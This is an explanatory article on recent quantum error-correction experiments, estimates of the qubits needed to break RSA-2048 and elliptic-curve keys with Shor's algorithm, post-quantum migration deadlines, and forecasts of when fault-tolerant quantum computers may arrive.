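Google's 2024 experiment tested whether larger surface codes were more reliable. The team ran a distance-7 code on Willow's grid and compared it with four distance-5 codes and nine distance-3 codes on smaller parts of the same grid. Each run prepared a logical state, checked it for up to 250 cycles, and measured whether it had survived.

The error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance rose by two, reaching 0.143% per cycle at distance 7. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. By 2025 Google had lowered the error rate to 0.077%, partly by using reinforcement learning to adjust more than a thousand control settings.

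Willow's chip design also had a problem that larger codes might not solve. On the 72-qubit chip, the team ran a simpler code that corrects only one type of error, at distances up to 29. The code's error rate stopped falling at about 10^-10 per cycle because bursts of errors, whose cause the team didn't know, hit roughly 30 neighbouring qubits about once an hour.

Other groups have crossed the threshold. China's Zuchongzhi 3.2 chip ran a distance-7 surface code whose errors fell as the distance grew, according to Geo News' *China challenges Google in quantum error correction with Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor* (2025). A Harvard-led team working with MIT and the company QuEra crossed it using 448 neutral atoms. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) reports that the system combined dozens of layers of error correction with logical entanglement and magic states. Dolev Bluvstein, the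 lead author, called the design "conceptually scalable" but said that many technical challenges remained before a computer with millions of qubits could be built.

### Helios

In September 2026 Berthusen's team at Quantinuum reported an error rate of 4.6 × 10^-5 per logical qubit per cycle with the C4-Helix code (95% confidence interval 2.0 × 10^-5 to about 1.1 × 10^-4). In random sequences of Clifford gates on the code's two logical qubits, the team measured an error rate of 2.8 × 10^-4 per gate, about a quarter of the rate on unprotected qubits.

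The October experiment used colour codes, which need more qubits but had fewer errors. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) prepared a logical qubit in one of six states, ran 20 cycles of checks and tested whether the state had changed.

| Distance | Data qubits | All qubits | Runs | Failures | Errors per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
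| 3 | 7 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10^-4 |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10^-5 |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10^-6 |

The fitted suppression factor is 12, with an uncertainty range of roughly 10 to 15. Part of the improvement came from reducing leakage, in which an ion slips into a state that is neither 0 nor 1 and disrupts every gate that involves it. Laser pulses pushed leaked ions back during the calculation, which cut the logical error rate by a factor of 4 at distance 3 and a factor of 8 at distance 5.

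The headline figure of five errors per million cycles is based on only three failures and has an uncertainty range of 3 to 9 per million. The error rate fell 14-fold between distances 3 and 5, but less than eightfold between distances 5 and 7. The smaller second drop could easily be due to chance, because a 12-fold drop would have produced about two failures instead of three.

Quantinuum (2026) compares the colour code, which needs up to 37 qubits per logical qubit, with the Helix code, which needs 10, but both figures include only data qubits. The distance-7 experiment used 73 qubits in total.

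Logical gates had about seven errors per 100,000. The team tested them only up to distance 5, because two distance-7 blocks need 146 qubits and Helios has 98. Storage at distance 5 had 3.8 errors per 100,000 cycles, so at equal distance a gate's error rate was less than twice that of a storage cycle, and the gate involved two logical qubits instead of one. New Scientist described gates as roughly ten times worse than storage, but most of that gap comes from comparing different code sizes. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech told the magazine that it remains to be seen whether error rates will stay as low in more complex operations.

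The more important limitation is that these were all Clifford gates. Lavasani's team still has to show that its colour-code magic states improve with distance, and run a complete program with real-time decoding. In the October experiment, the team decoded all the data afterwards.

### How many qubits a large machine would need

For a target error rate of one in a trillion, Quantinuum estimates that a future trapped-ion computer could support 100 logical qubits with about 30,000 physical qubits, while a superconducting one would need about 900,000.

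The published results allow a rough check. The error rate has to fall from 5 × 10^-6 to 10^-12. If it falls by a factor of 12 each time the code distance increases by two, six increases lead to distance 19 and an error rate of 1.7 × 10^-12, slightly above the target, and seven lead to distance 21 and 1.4 × 10^-13. The colour code needs 271 data qubits at distance 19 and 331 at distance 21, so 100 logical qubits would need 27,100 to 33,100 data qubits.

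That matches Quantinuum's 30,000 only if check qubits are excluded. With one check qubit per check, as in the experiment, the total is 54,100 to 66,100. A trapped-ion machine could reuse a smaller set of check qubits by moving them around, but each cycle would take longer.

Willow starts from an error rate of 1.43 × 10^-3 with a suppression factor of 2.14, so it would take 28 steps to reach 10^-12. That means distance 63 and 7,937 physical qubits per logical qubit, or about 794,000 physical qubits for 100 logical qubits. Google's team also tried a second decoder, which gave a suppression factor of 2.04 and an error rate of 1.71 × 10^-3. With that decoder, the machine would need distance 67 and 898,000 physical qubits, which is very close to Quantinuum's estimate for a superconducting machine.

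The next table counts all physical qubits, including check qubits, for one logical qubit at different target error rates.

| Target error rate per cycle | Colour code, from Helios's results | Surface code, from Willow's 2024 results |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 121 (distance 9) | 1,457 (distance 27) |
| 10^-10 | 433 (distance 17) | 5,201 (distance 51) |
| 10^-12 | 661 (distance 21) | 7,937 (distance 63) |

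On this count Helios's advantage is about 12-fold, while Quantinuum's two estimates imply 30-fold. The advantage is still large and comes mostly from the suppression factor. Google's improved error rate of 0.077% reduces Willow's code distance by only one step if the factor stays at 2.14, and the total for 100 logical qubits would still be about 744,000. But a modest improvement in superconducting qubits could remove much of the difference. If Google halved Willow's physical error rate, the formula predicts a suppression factor of 4.28 and a starting error rate 16 times lower, which would reduce the distance to 33 and the total to about 218,000.

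All these estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. The Helios experiment covered about 600,000 cycles at distance 7, far too few to reveal a burst that occurs once in a billion cycles. The bursts on Google's chip would have kept its error rate a hundred times above the target, whatever the distance. The estimates also cover only storage, so a working computer would need more qubits to make magic states. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who wasn't involved in the study, was more cautious than Quantinuum and said that a scaled-up version could be useful with "less than a million physical qubits".

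### Speed

Helios's cycles appear to be more than 4,000 times as long as Willow's. Lavasani's team found that its neural-network decoders took 0.35 to 0.52 milliseconds per cycle at distance 7, about ten times faster than Helios produced results to decode, which implies a Helios cycle of roughly 5 milliseconds.

A computer with 100 logical qubits, each with an error rate of 10^-12 per cycle, could run for an average of ten billion cycles before an error. That would take three hours at Willow's speed and 19 months at Helios's, so a computer can be accurate enough for a long calculation but too slow to finish it in a useful time.

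But the two differ less in logical gate speed than in cycle time. A surface code on a fixed grid typically needs about d cycles for a gate between two logical qubits, or about 70 microseconds at distance 63, so one microsecond is a best case for a protected gate. Helios needed only one cycle of checks for every seven logical gates. If the gates take about as long as the checks, each logical gate would take 1 or 2 milliseconds, perhaps 20 times as long as Willow's.

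*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor et al., 2026) proposes a benchmark called QUOPS that measures both size and speed. The size score is the largest standard circuit a machine can run successfully, and the speed score is the number of useful operations it completes per second at that size, counting the time spent on repeated or discarded runs. Quantinuum reports that Helios ran much larger circuits than Willow, while Willow was faster on small ones. Factoring a 2,048-bit number or calculating the energy of FeMoco within five days would take circuits about 100,000 times larger than any that current processors can run without error correction.

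### Hard cases

A count of logical qubits means little without their error rate, because companies can get very different counts from the same machine. Quantinuum has described Helios's 98 physical qubits as 94 logical qubits with error detection or 48 with error correction. With the distance-7 colour code, Helios has room for one logical qubit.

A stored qubit that takes part in no gates is a quantum memory. Willow's 2024 experiment and the best Helios result are both memory tests, so neither counts as even a small version of a large quantum computer. They are still the best available evidence on how many qubits such a computer would need, because every logical gate depends on the same error checks.

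Results that keep only the runs without a detected error are harder to judge. Detecting an error takes less protection than correcting it, and discarding doubtful runs can make a machine look much better. Berthusen and colleagues cut the Helix code's error rate from 4.6 × 10^-5 to 9.3 × 10^-6 by discarding the 0.4% of runs with the lowest decoder confidence. Microsoft and Quantinuum's 800-fold improvement, from an error rate of 0.8% to 0.001%, came from work that also combined correction with discarding. The 48 logical qubits in the 2023 experiment by Bluvstein's team used small error-detecting codes, and IBM (2026) reported 70 logical qubits in circuits that also make errors detectable.

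Discarding runs works for short calculations but not for long ones. The Helix experiment discarded about one run for every 10,000 cycles of a logical qubit. A calculation with 100 logical qubits running for 1,000 cycles would have 100,000 such cycles, so at that rate only about one run in 22,000 would be kept. A large-scale computer therefore has to correct errors and continue. It can still discard magic states, because it can test each one before using it and, if it fails, make another without restarting the calculation.

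Simulated codes can show what better hardware would make possible, but they aren't evidence that a machine exists. QuEra's design, which uses two physical qubits per logical qubit, is a simulated code. Quantinuum has run a code with the same ratio on real hardware by nesting one error-detecting code inside another. Quantinuum's *Skinny Logic* reports that the logical qubits beat physical ones in every test. But the code can correct only small errors, so it isn't suitable for long calculations despite its low ratio.

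The larger Helix codes are designed to use few data qubits per logical qubit while protecting strongly against errors. One would store two logical qubits in 100 data qubits at distance 18, according to Quantum Computing Report (2026). That is 50 data qubits per logical qubit, compared with 271 for a colour code at distance 19. Simulations suggest that the existing 20-qubit version could reach error rates of 10^-6 to 10^-8 if physical gates became as accurate as those already demonstrated in smaller trapped-ion experiments. If a larger Helix code performed as well as the colour code has so far, 100 logical qubits might need only 5,000 data qubits, but Helios is too small to test such a code.

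## Breaking encryption with a quantum computer

A large-scale quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet connections. Both are kinds of public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line, and lets a computer prove its identity with a digital signature. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists other things that depend on elliptic curves, including software updates, electronic passports and encrypted messaging.

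An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from N becomes very hard as N grows. N is usually 2,048 bits long, or 617 digits. NIST, the American standards agency, estimates that breaking such a key with an ordinary computer would take about 2^112 operations. A zettaflop computer would need about 165,000 years for that, even if each operation took only one FLOP.

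Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the point reached by adding together k copies of a fixed starting point. Repeated doubling makes the public key quick to compute, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to work backwards from it to k. In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that solves both this problem and factoring by finding how often a pattern repeats.

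### How Shor's algorithm works

To factor 15, we pick a smaller number that shares no factor with it, such as 7. Dividing the powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1. These then repeat in the same order, so the period is 4.

7^4 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, so 15 divides 7^4 − 1. That number equals (7^2 − 1) × (7^2 + 1), or 48 × 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, so the factors of 15 are 3 and 5. An ordinary computer finds common divisors very quickly, even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

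Some starting numbers fail. For example, the powers of 14 have period 2, so the same steps give 13 × 15, which yields only the useless divisors 1 and 15. The algorithm then has to try another starting number. For a product of two odd primes, at least half of the starting numbers work.

Only the search for the period is quantum. For a 2,048-bit number the period can be hundreds of digits long, so an ordinary computer can't list the powers until they repeat. A quantum computer would find the period of 7 in four steps:

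1. Put four qubits into an equal combination of the exponents 0 to 15.
2. Calculate the remainder of 7^x for all these exponents together, in a second set of qubits.
3. Measure the second set. If the result is 4, only the exponents that give a remainder of 4 are left, which are 2, 6, 10 and 14.
4. Apply an operation called the quantum Fourier transform to the first set, and measure it.

Without the transform, the last measurement would give one of the four exponents at random, which would not reveal their spacing. For each possible result y, the transform rotates the amplitude of exponent x by xy/16 of a full circle and adds up the four amplitudes. When y is 1, the amplitudes point at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, so they cancel. When y is 4, they all point at 180 degrees and reinforce one another. The only possible results are 0, 4, 8 and 12, which are equally likely. Dividing 4 or 12 by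 16 gives 1/4 or 3/4, and the denominator, 4, is the period. A result of 0 or 8 doesn't give the period, so the computer has to run again.

For elliptic curves, the computer adds *a* copies of the starting point to *b* copies of the public key. The public key is *k* copies of the starting point, so raising *b* by one and lowering *a* by *k* leaves the sum unchanged, and finding that pattern reveals *k*. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) formalises the attacks on RSA-2048 and on P-256, a common elliptic curve, in the proof-checking language Lean.

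Step 2 takes most of the computation. For a real RSA key, it is a long series of multiplications built from Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1. These gates use up magic states, so how hard an attack is to run depends mainly on how many Toffoli gates and logical qubits it needs.

### Estimates for RSA

Gidney and Ekerå estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019) that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA integer in eight hours. They assumed superconducting qubits on a flat grid, each connected only to its neighbours, with one error per thousand gates and one error-correction cycle per microsecond. Their circuit needs about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates.

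Six years later, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) kept those assumptions and reduced the machine to under a million qubits, with a running time of under a week. Much of the saving comes from a method that Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher published in 2024. It works with remainders for one small prime at a time, much as Ozaki II does for matrices, and adds each prime's contribution to a short running total, so the qubits don't have to hold whole 2,048-bit numbers as they did in the older circuit. Gidney's version uses 21-bit primes and a 33-bit total, so it needs only about 1,400 logical qubits. The total is slightly wrong, but the period can still be found from a sequence that repeats approximately. This version needs more gates than the older circuit, about 6.5 billion in total.

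Gidney also stores the roughly 1,280 logical qubits that hold the exponent more densely. They are idle most of the time, so they go into nested codes that use 430 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 1,352. The areas that make magic states shrink to a tenth of their size because cultivation replaces the first stage of distillation. In the detailed count, the design needs 897,864 physical qubits. A run takes 12 hours and gives only part of the answer, so factoring one number takes about nine runs, or five days after allowing for failed ones.

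Even this estimate depends on better qubits than Google's Willow chip had in 2024. Gidney expects a code distance of 25 to bring the error rate to 10^-15 per cycle. With Willow's measured suppression factor of 2.14, reaching that rate would take a distance of 81 and about ten times as many physical qubits for each actively used logical qubit.

Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. The lower estimates from 2026 change those assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) replaces the surface code with a qLDPC code that stores 16 logical qubits in 1,020 physical qubits, or about 64 physical qubits per logical qubit. It estimates that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number in about a month. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost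 of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, called the work serious and the claim plausible, though he had not checked the details.

The code needs connections between distant qubits. Babbush's team at Google objected that each qubit would have to connect to ten others, and that the codes lacked efficient decoders and extensive simulations. In September, Webster, Peham and Cohen (2026) addressed part of this objection in *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight*. They cut the connections to eight per qubit and simulated the error rates, which raised the total to about 120,000 qubits. Babbush's team said nobody had yet demonstrated even seven connections per qubit, some of them long, in a superconducting device. They think half a million simpler qubits would probably be easier to build than 100,000 of these. Google builds the simpler kind, but the argument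 is reasonable because extra wiring could raise the error rate.

Neutral-atom machines avoid the wiring problem by moving their qubits. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), from Caltech and the company Oratomic, used codes that pack 1,480 logical qubits into 5,278 data qubits, or fewer than four data qubits per logical qubit. Their smallest design needs only about 10,000 qubits, but it would take three years to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key and 120 years to break RSA-2048, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. A design with about 102,000 qubits could break RSA-2048 in 97 days.

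The 97-day figure is less certain than the qubit counts, and Cain's team calls it preliminary. It requires running up to 1,160 Toffoli gates at once, but simulations of the method for doing this have covered only about ten simultaneous measurements. It also assumes that each cycle takes one millisecond, whereas cycles in a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but have run error-corrected programs on only about 500.

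*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest qubit estimate with a short running time. It estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, or 610,530 qubits and 1.25 hours. Most of the team works at Alice & Bob, a French company that builds cat qubits, which are superconducting circuits that store a qubit in the light inside a cavity. Adding photons makes bit flips exponentially rarer but increases phase errors only linearly, so a simpler error-correcting code can concentrate on phase errors.

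These figures require a qubit to go about 100 years between bit flips. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* gives the company's measured average as 44 minutes, over a million times shorter. If the average were about an hour, the extra protection needed would raise the total to roughly 45,000 qubits. This higher estimate seems more useful because the company's measured average is close to an hour.

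Better circuits would help on any hardware. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes circuits, found by a search guided by language models, that cut the expected number of Toffoli gates from Gidney's 6.5 billion to under a billion. The Pinnacle design performs these gates one after another, so its month-long run could shrink to about five days if the new circuits fit in the same number of logical qubits.

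### Estimates for elliptic curves

Elliptic-curve keys are easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA keys because they are much shorter. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key protects against ordinary computers at least as well as a 2,048-bit RSA key.

Babbush and colleagues designed one circuit with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier circuit for a single key needed roughly 200 million gates and more than 2,200 logical qubits. Either new circuit would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits on a grid like the one Gidney assumed. Each gate has to wait about 10 microseconds for the control system to process a measurement, and the team allows another 5 microseconds for overhead. At 15 microseconds each, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million take about 23.

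The team kept the circuits secret so that attackers couldn't use them. Instead it published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning the details. The proof shows that the team has a circuit of the stated size that adds curve points correctly on 9,000 random tests. This supports the gate count, but outsiders still have to judge the estimate of physical qubits.

Running time matters for Bitcoin, which uses a 256-bit curve. A payment can reveal the sender's public key before the network records the transaction, and recording it takes about ten minutes on average. Half of the quantum calculation doesn't depend on the key, so an attacker could do that half in advance, finish the rest 9 to 12 minutes after seeing the key, and sometimes redirect the payment. A slower machine could still attack keys that stay visible for longer. More than 1.7 million bitcoins are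 in an old type of address that shows the public key permanently.

Newer designs are faster or smaller. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites circuits for Bitcoin's curve with 24.9 million to 28.2 million Toffoli gates. At Google's assumed speed, the smallest of these would take about six minutes to run, even without advance preparation. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 20,000 trapped-ion qubits would be enough for a slower attack.

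| Key | Estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | Running time | Physical error rate | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% | 1 µs |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, 2025 | superconducting grid | under 1 million | under a week | 0.1% | 1 µs |
| RSA-2048 | Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | long connections | under 100,000 | about a month | 0.1% | 1 µs |
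| RSA-2048 | Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | neutral atoms | 102,000 | 97 days | about 0.1% | 1 ms |
| RSA-2048 | Webster and colleagues, September 2026 | superconducting, eight connections | 120,000 | about a month | 0.1% | 1 µs |
| RSA-2048 | Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05%, phase errors only | 1 µs |
| 256-bit curve | Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | superconducting grid | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | 0.1% | 1 µs |
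| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | neutral atoms | 26,000 | 10 days | about 0.1% | 1 ms |
| 256-bit curve | Häner and colleagues, September 2026 | trapped ions | 20,000 | 26 days | – | – |
| 256-bit curve | Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | cat qubits | 29,588 | 62 minutes | 0.05%, phase errors only | 1 µs |

Cycle time can affect the number of qubits needed as much as the choice of error-correcting code does. With one-millisecond cycles, the original Pinnacle design would need 9.5 million qubits to factor a 2,048-bit number in a month.

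### Recording now, decrypting later

An attacker can collect encrypted data before there is a quantum computer to decrypt it. When two computers open a secure connection, they use public-key cryptography to agree on a symmetric key, a shared secret that encrypts everything they send afterwards. Someone who records the whole exchange can store it until a quantum computer can recover that key. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

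Signatures are mostly less urgent, because a forgery made in the future can't change a login from years earlier. Long-lived equipment is an exception. If a device checks software updates against a key built into its hardware, the owner may be unable to replace that key later.

Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, devised a test of whether an organisation is moving to safe encryption fast enough. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the number of years the move will take, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data will become readable while it must still be secret.

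Suppose an American agency has files that must stay secret for ten years and will finish migrating at the end of 2030. Counting from December 2026, x is 10 and y is 4. If the machine arrives at the end of 2035, a date chosen only for illustration, z is 9, which is less than x + y = 14. A file sent in December 2030 has to stay secret until December 2040, but an attacker who recorded it could read it five years early. Even migrating immediately wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a file already sent in December 2026 has to stay secret until the end of 2036, a year after the machine arrives. Payment details that lose their value after three years would be safe, since 3 + 4 = 7 is less than 9.

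Mosca's inequality doesn't account for how much machine time each attack takes. Gidney's design could break only about 70 RSA keys a year, while Google's could break 23,000 to 29,000 elliptic-curve keys a year. Many connections use a fresh key every time, so breaking one key may reveal only one conversation. The owners of the first machines would probably choose their targets carefully, and governments would be likelier targets than most people.

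Symmetric encryption is much less vulnerable. AES, the most widely used kind, has no known structure that Shor's algorithm can exploit, so an attacker would have to search for the key with Grover's algorithm. For a 128-bit key, that takes roughly 2^64 steps in a row, or 585,000 years at a microsecond per step. A 256-bit key takes about 2^128 steps.

### New standards and deadlines

NIST has standardised replacements for the vulnerable methods. These replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers. The NSA's list of algorithms for national security systems, as presented by Stern (2026), keeps AES with 256-bit keys and specifies ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA-87 for signatures.

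Both rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, the public key is a set of equations whose unknowns are the private key, with a small random error added to each equation. School algebra would find the unknowns if there were no errors, but each step of the algebra makes the errors larger until they hide the answer. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve the equations despite the errors, even with a quantum computer.

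The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, sets the main American deadlines for civilian systems. Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the dates for national security systems.

| Systems | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| National security systems, new purchases | quantum-resistant algorithms | from 1 January 2027 |
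| Most important civilian federal systems | post-quantum key agreement | 31 December 2030 |
| Federal contractors, under a rule still to be proposed in June 2026 | NIST's standards, including post-quantum ones | 31 December 2030 |
| Most important civilian federal systems | post-quantum signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| All national security systems | full quantum resistance | 2035 |

The order sets a 2030 deadline only for "high value assets" and "high impact systems", though some press reports apply it to the whole federal government. A follow-up memorandum, the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), directs agencies to plan the change and exempts national security systems. A NIST draft goes further and proposes discouraging the old public-key methods after 2030 and banning them after 2035. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by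 2030, but he supports those dates because he thinks security shouldn't depend on progress being slow.

The replacements may also have weaknesses. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased Claude model had found a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack doesn't break either standard. Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves, as Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports. Two days after the disclosure, the NSA urged faster migration, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

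The discovery is a poor reason to delay migrating. Daniele Micciancio of UC San Diego pointed out that organisations that stop migrating will be left with RSA, which takes far fewer quantum resources to break. Hybrid schemes reduce the risk by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. If the new method turns out to have a weakness, the connection is no less secure than before.

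### Attacks with ordinary computers

Attacks that don't need a quantum computer are improving too. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys, a size that standards no longer allow.

One weakness concerns signatures. Some systems add fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it to make forgery harder. The agents showed that padding gives no protection if the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. Their attack is 1,600 times better than the best previous one and takes less than a thousandth of the computing needed to factor the key, according to iXBT's *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026). The other weakness reduces the computing needed to factor many keys of the same length, by a factor of 30 for each additional 1,024-bit key.

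Neither result threatens 2,048-bit keys. Late-November rumours that an AI company had broken RSA-2048 were also unfounded, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. The newspaper reports that an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, an effort that took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips.

AES has held up better. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attacks on a weakened version of AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. That version scrambles the data in 7 rounds, while the full cipher uses 10 and remains unbroken.

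## Forecasts of when large quantum computers arrive

Several companies plan to build a fault-tolerant quantum computer by about 2030. Most outside forecasts give later dates, but many of them are for a bigger machine that can break encryption.

### The developers' plans

Companies describe their plans in different units, so the table converts error rates into the average number of operations before an error. For example, a rate of 10^-8 becomes 100 million.

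| Machine | Planned for | Logical qubits | Operations before an error | Physical qubits | Plan dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuEra | 2026 | 100 | – | over 10,000 | 2024 |
| PsiQuantum, Brisbane | end of 2027 | – | – | about 1 million | 2024 |
| IBM Starling | 2029 | 200 | 100 million | – | 2025 |
| Quantinuum Apollo | 2029 | hundreds | 100,000 to 10 billion | thousands | 2024 |
| IonQ | 2030 | 40,000 to 80,000 | over 1 trillion | 2 million | 2025 |
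| IBM Blue Jay | 2033 or later | 2,000 | 1 billion | – | 2025 |
| Google's final milestone | no date | – | 10 trillion | 1 million | – |

The Starling and Blue Jay figures come from IBM's roadmap, and the rest come from the other companies' announcements. Google said in 2021 that it aimed to have a useful error-corrected computer by 2029, but the last milestone on its list has no date. Woollacott (2026) reports in *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* that Google has since predicted that the threat to encryption is about three years away.

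Starling would have twice the minimum number of logical qubits for a large-scale machine, but its 100 million operations imply an error rate of about 10^-8, which is a hundred times too high. Starling would also be too small to break encryption. Blue Jay might be able to break elliptic-curve cryptography, since the circuits from Babbush's team at Google need at most 1,450 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. Each Toffoli gate takes about four T gates, so the circuits would need at most about 360 million T gates, well within Blue Jay's one billion operations.

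Some of the plans depend on much better codes than anyone has run at scale. IonQ's figures for 2030 allow 25 to 50 physical qubits per logical qubit at an error rate of 10^-12. Extrapolating from Helios's colour-code results gives 661. With that colour code, Apollo's 5,000 physical qubits would hold only about 11 logical qubits at an error rate of 10^-10, so Quantinuum would need one of its denser codes to reach hundreds.

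### Whether IBM met its 2026 milestone

IBM's plan has the most detailed intermediate steps, so it is the easiest to check. IBM (2025) promised that a processor called Kookaburra would combine a quantum memory with logic operations in 2026, and that Cockatoo would link two Kookaburra modules in 2027. IBM plans several linked modules and magic state distillation for 2028, a year before Starling.

IBM doesn't seem to have met the Kookaburra milestone yet. In October, Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra, el procesador cuántico* said IBM would very likely present the chip at its developer conference, which began on 11 November. IBM's main hardware announcement that day (IBM, 2026) was about a different family of chips, Nighthawk, and doesn't mention Kookaburra. No other headline or summary on IBM's *Research and innovation news* page up to that date mentions it either. IBM still has until the end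 of December, and it said in October that its progress towards Starling "has remained on course".

IBM researcher Dial had warned that this step would be hard. Loon, the 2025 test chip, has 112 qubits and was the first to combine all the features that Kookaburra needs. Dial said in Live Science's *IBM unveils two new quantum processors* that every copy of those features has to work extremely well for the chip to act as a fault-tolerant memory, and that the yield might be low at first.

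### Earlier promises

| Promise | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IBM: a chip with over 1,000 qubits in 2023 | 2020 | kept, with 1,121 qubits |
| PsiQuantum: a commercial quantum computer by 2025 | 2021 | missed |
| IBM: a 4,158-qubit Kookaburra system in 2025 | 2022 | missed; IBM changed the design and the date |
| Quantinuum: Helios, with 96 qubits, in 2025 | 2024 | kept, with 98 qubits |
| QuEra: 30 logical qubits on 3,000 atoms in 2025 | 2024 | apparently missed |
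| IBM: 7,500 operations on Nighthawk by the end of 2026 | 2025 | kept in September 2026 |
| IBM: quantum advantage confirmed by others by the end of 2026 | 2025 | probably kept |

QuEra's result is "apparently missed" because neutral-atom teams had run error-corrected programs on only about 500 atoms by March 2026. For the last row, IBM and its partners announced three demonstrations of quantum advantage in July, and *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* (Vellante, 2026) describes the goal as generally considered met. The promise reported in Express Computer's *IBM delivers new quantum processors, software, and algorithm breakthroughs* was that the wider community would confirm the first cases, and confirmation can take longer than a few months. Better classical methods have overturned earlier claims of quantum advantage.

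IBM's claim that it delivered every milestone on its roadmap is hard to reconcile with the 2022 version, which scheduled Kookaburra for 2025 (Inside Quantum Technology, *IBM announces expanded Quantum Roadmap*). The Kookaburra planned in 2022 was also a different machine, a large set of linked chips without full error correction. IBM had good reasons to change its plan, because more qubits of the same quality would not have helped much. But anyone who planned around the 2022 date would have been disappointed.

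The companies have a better record of delivering chips with a promised number of qubits, especially within a year or two of the promise, than of delivering complete systems. IBM promised Starling, a complete system, four years ahead, so its 2029 date deserves less trust than the Nighthawk dates. In 2025 IBM planned to connect 1,000 Nighthawk qubits by 2028, and it now plans a 1,040-qubit system for 2027. These qubits lack full error correction, however, so their number is weak evidence of when Starling will work.

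### Expert surveys and forecasting sites

The longest-running survey is about when a quantum computer will be able to break widely used public-key encryption. For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts on behalf of the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. On average, the experts estimated a 28% to 49% chance of this happening within ten years, and half of them put the chance at roughly 50% or higher, according to *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*.

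Each expert picks a range of likelihoods. The survey averages the bottoms of those ranges to get the lower percentage and the tops to get the higher one, so the two percentages are not a confidence interval. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gave figures of about 19% and 34% a year earlier. The higher figure has since risen by 15 points, a big change in the experts' views compared with the three-point rise the year before.

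Twenty-six people is a small sample, and experts who work on quantum computers may be too hopeful about them. Mosca also runs a post-quantum security company. But *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* is dated 9 March 2026, so the experts answered before several of the papers that cut the number of qubits needed to break encryption, and they might give higher figures now.

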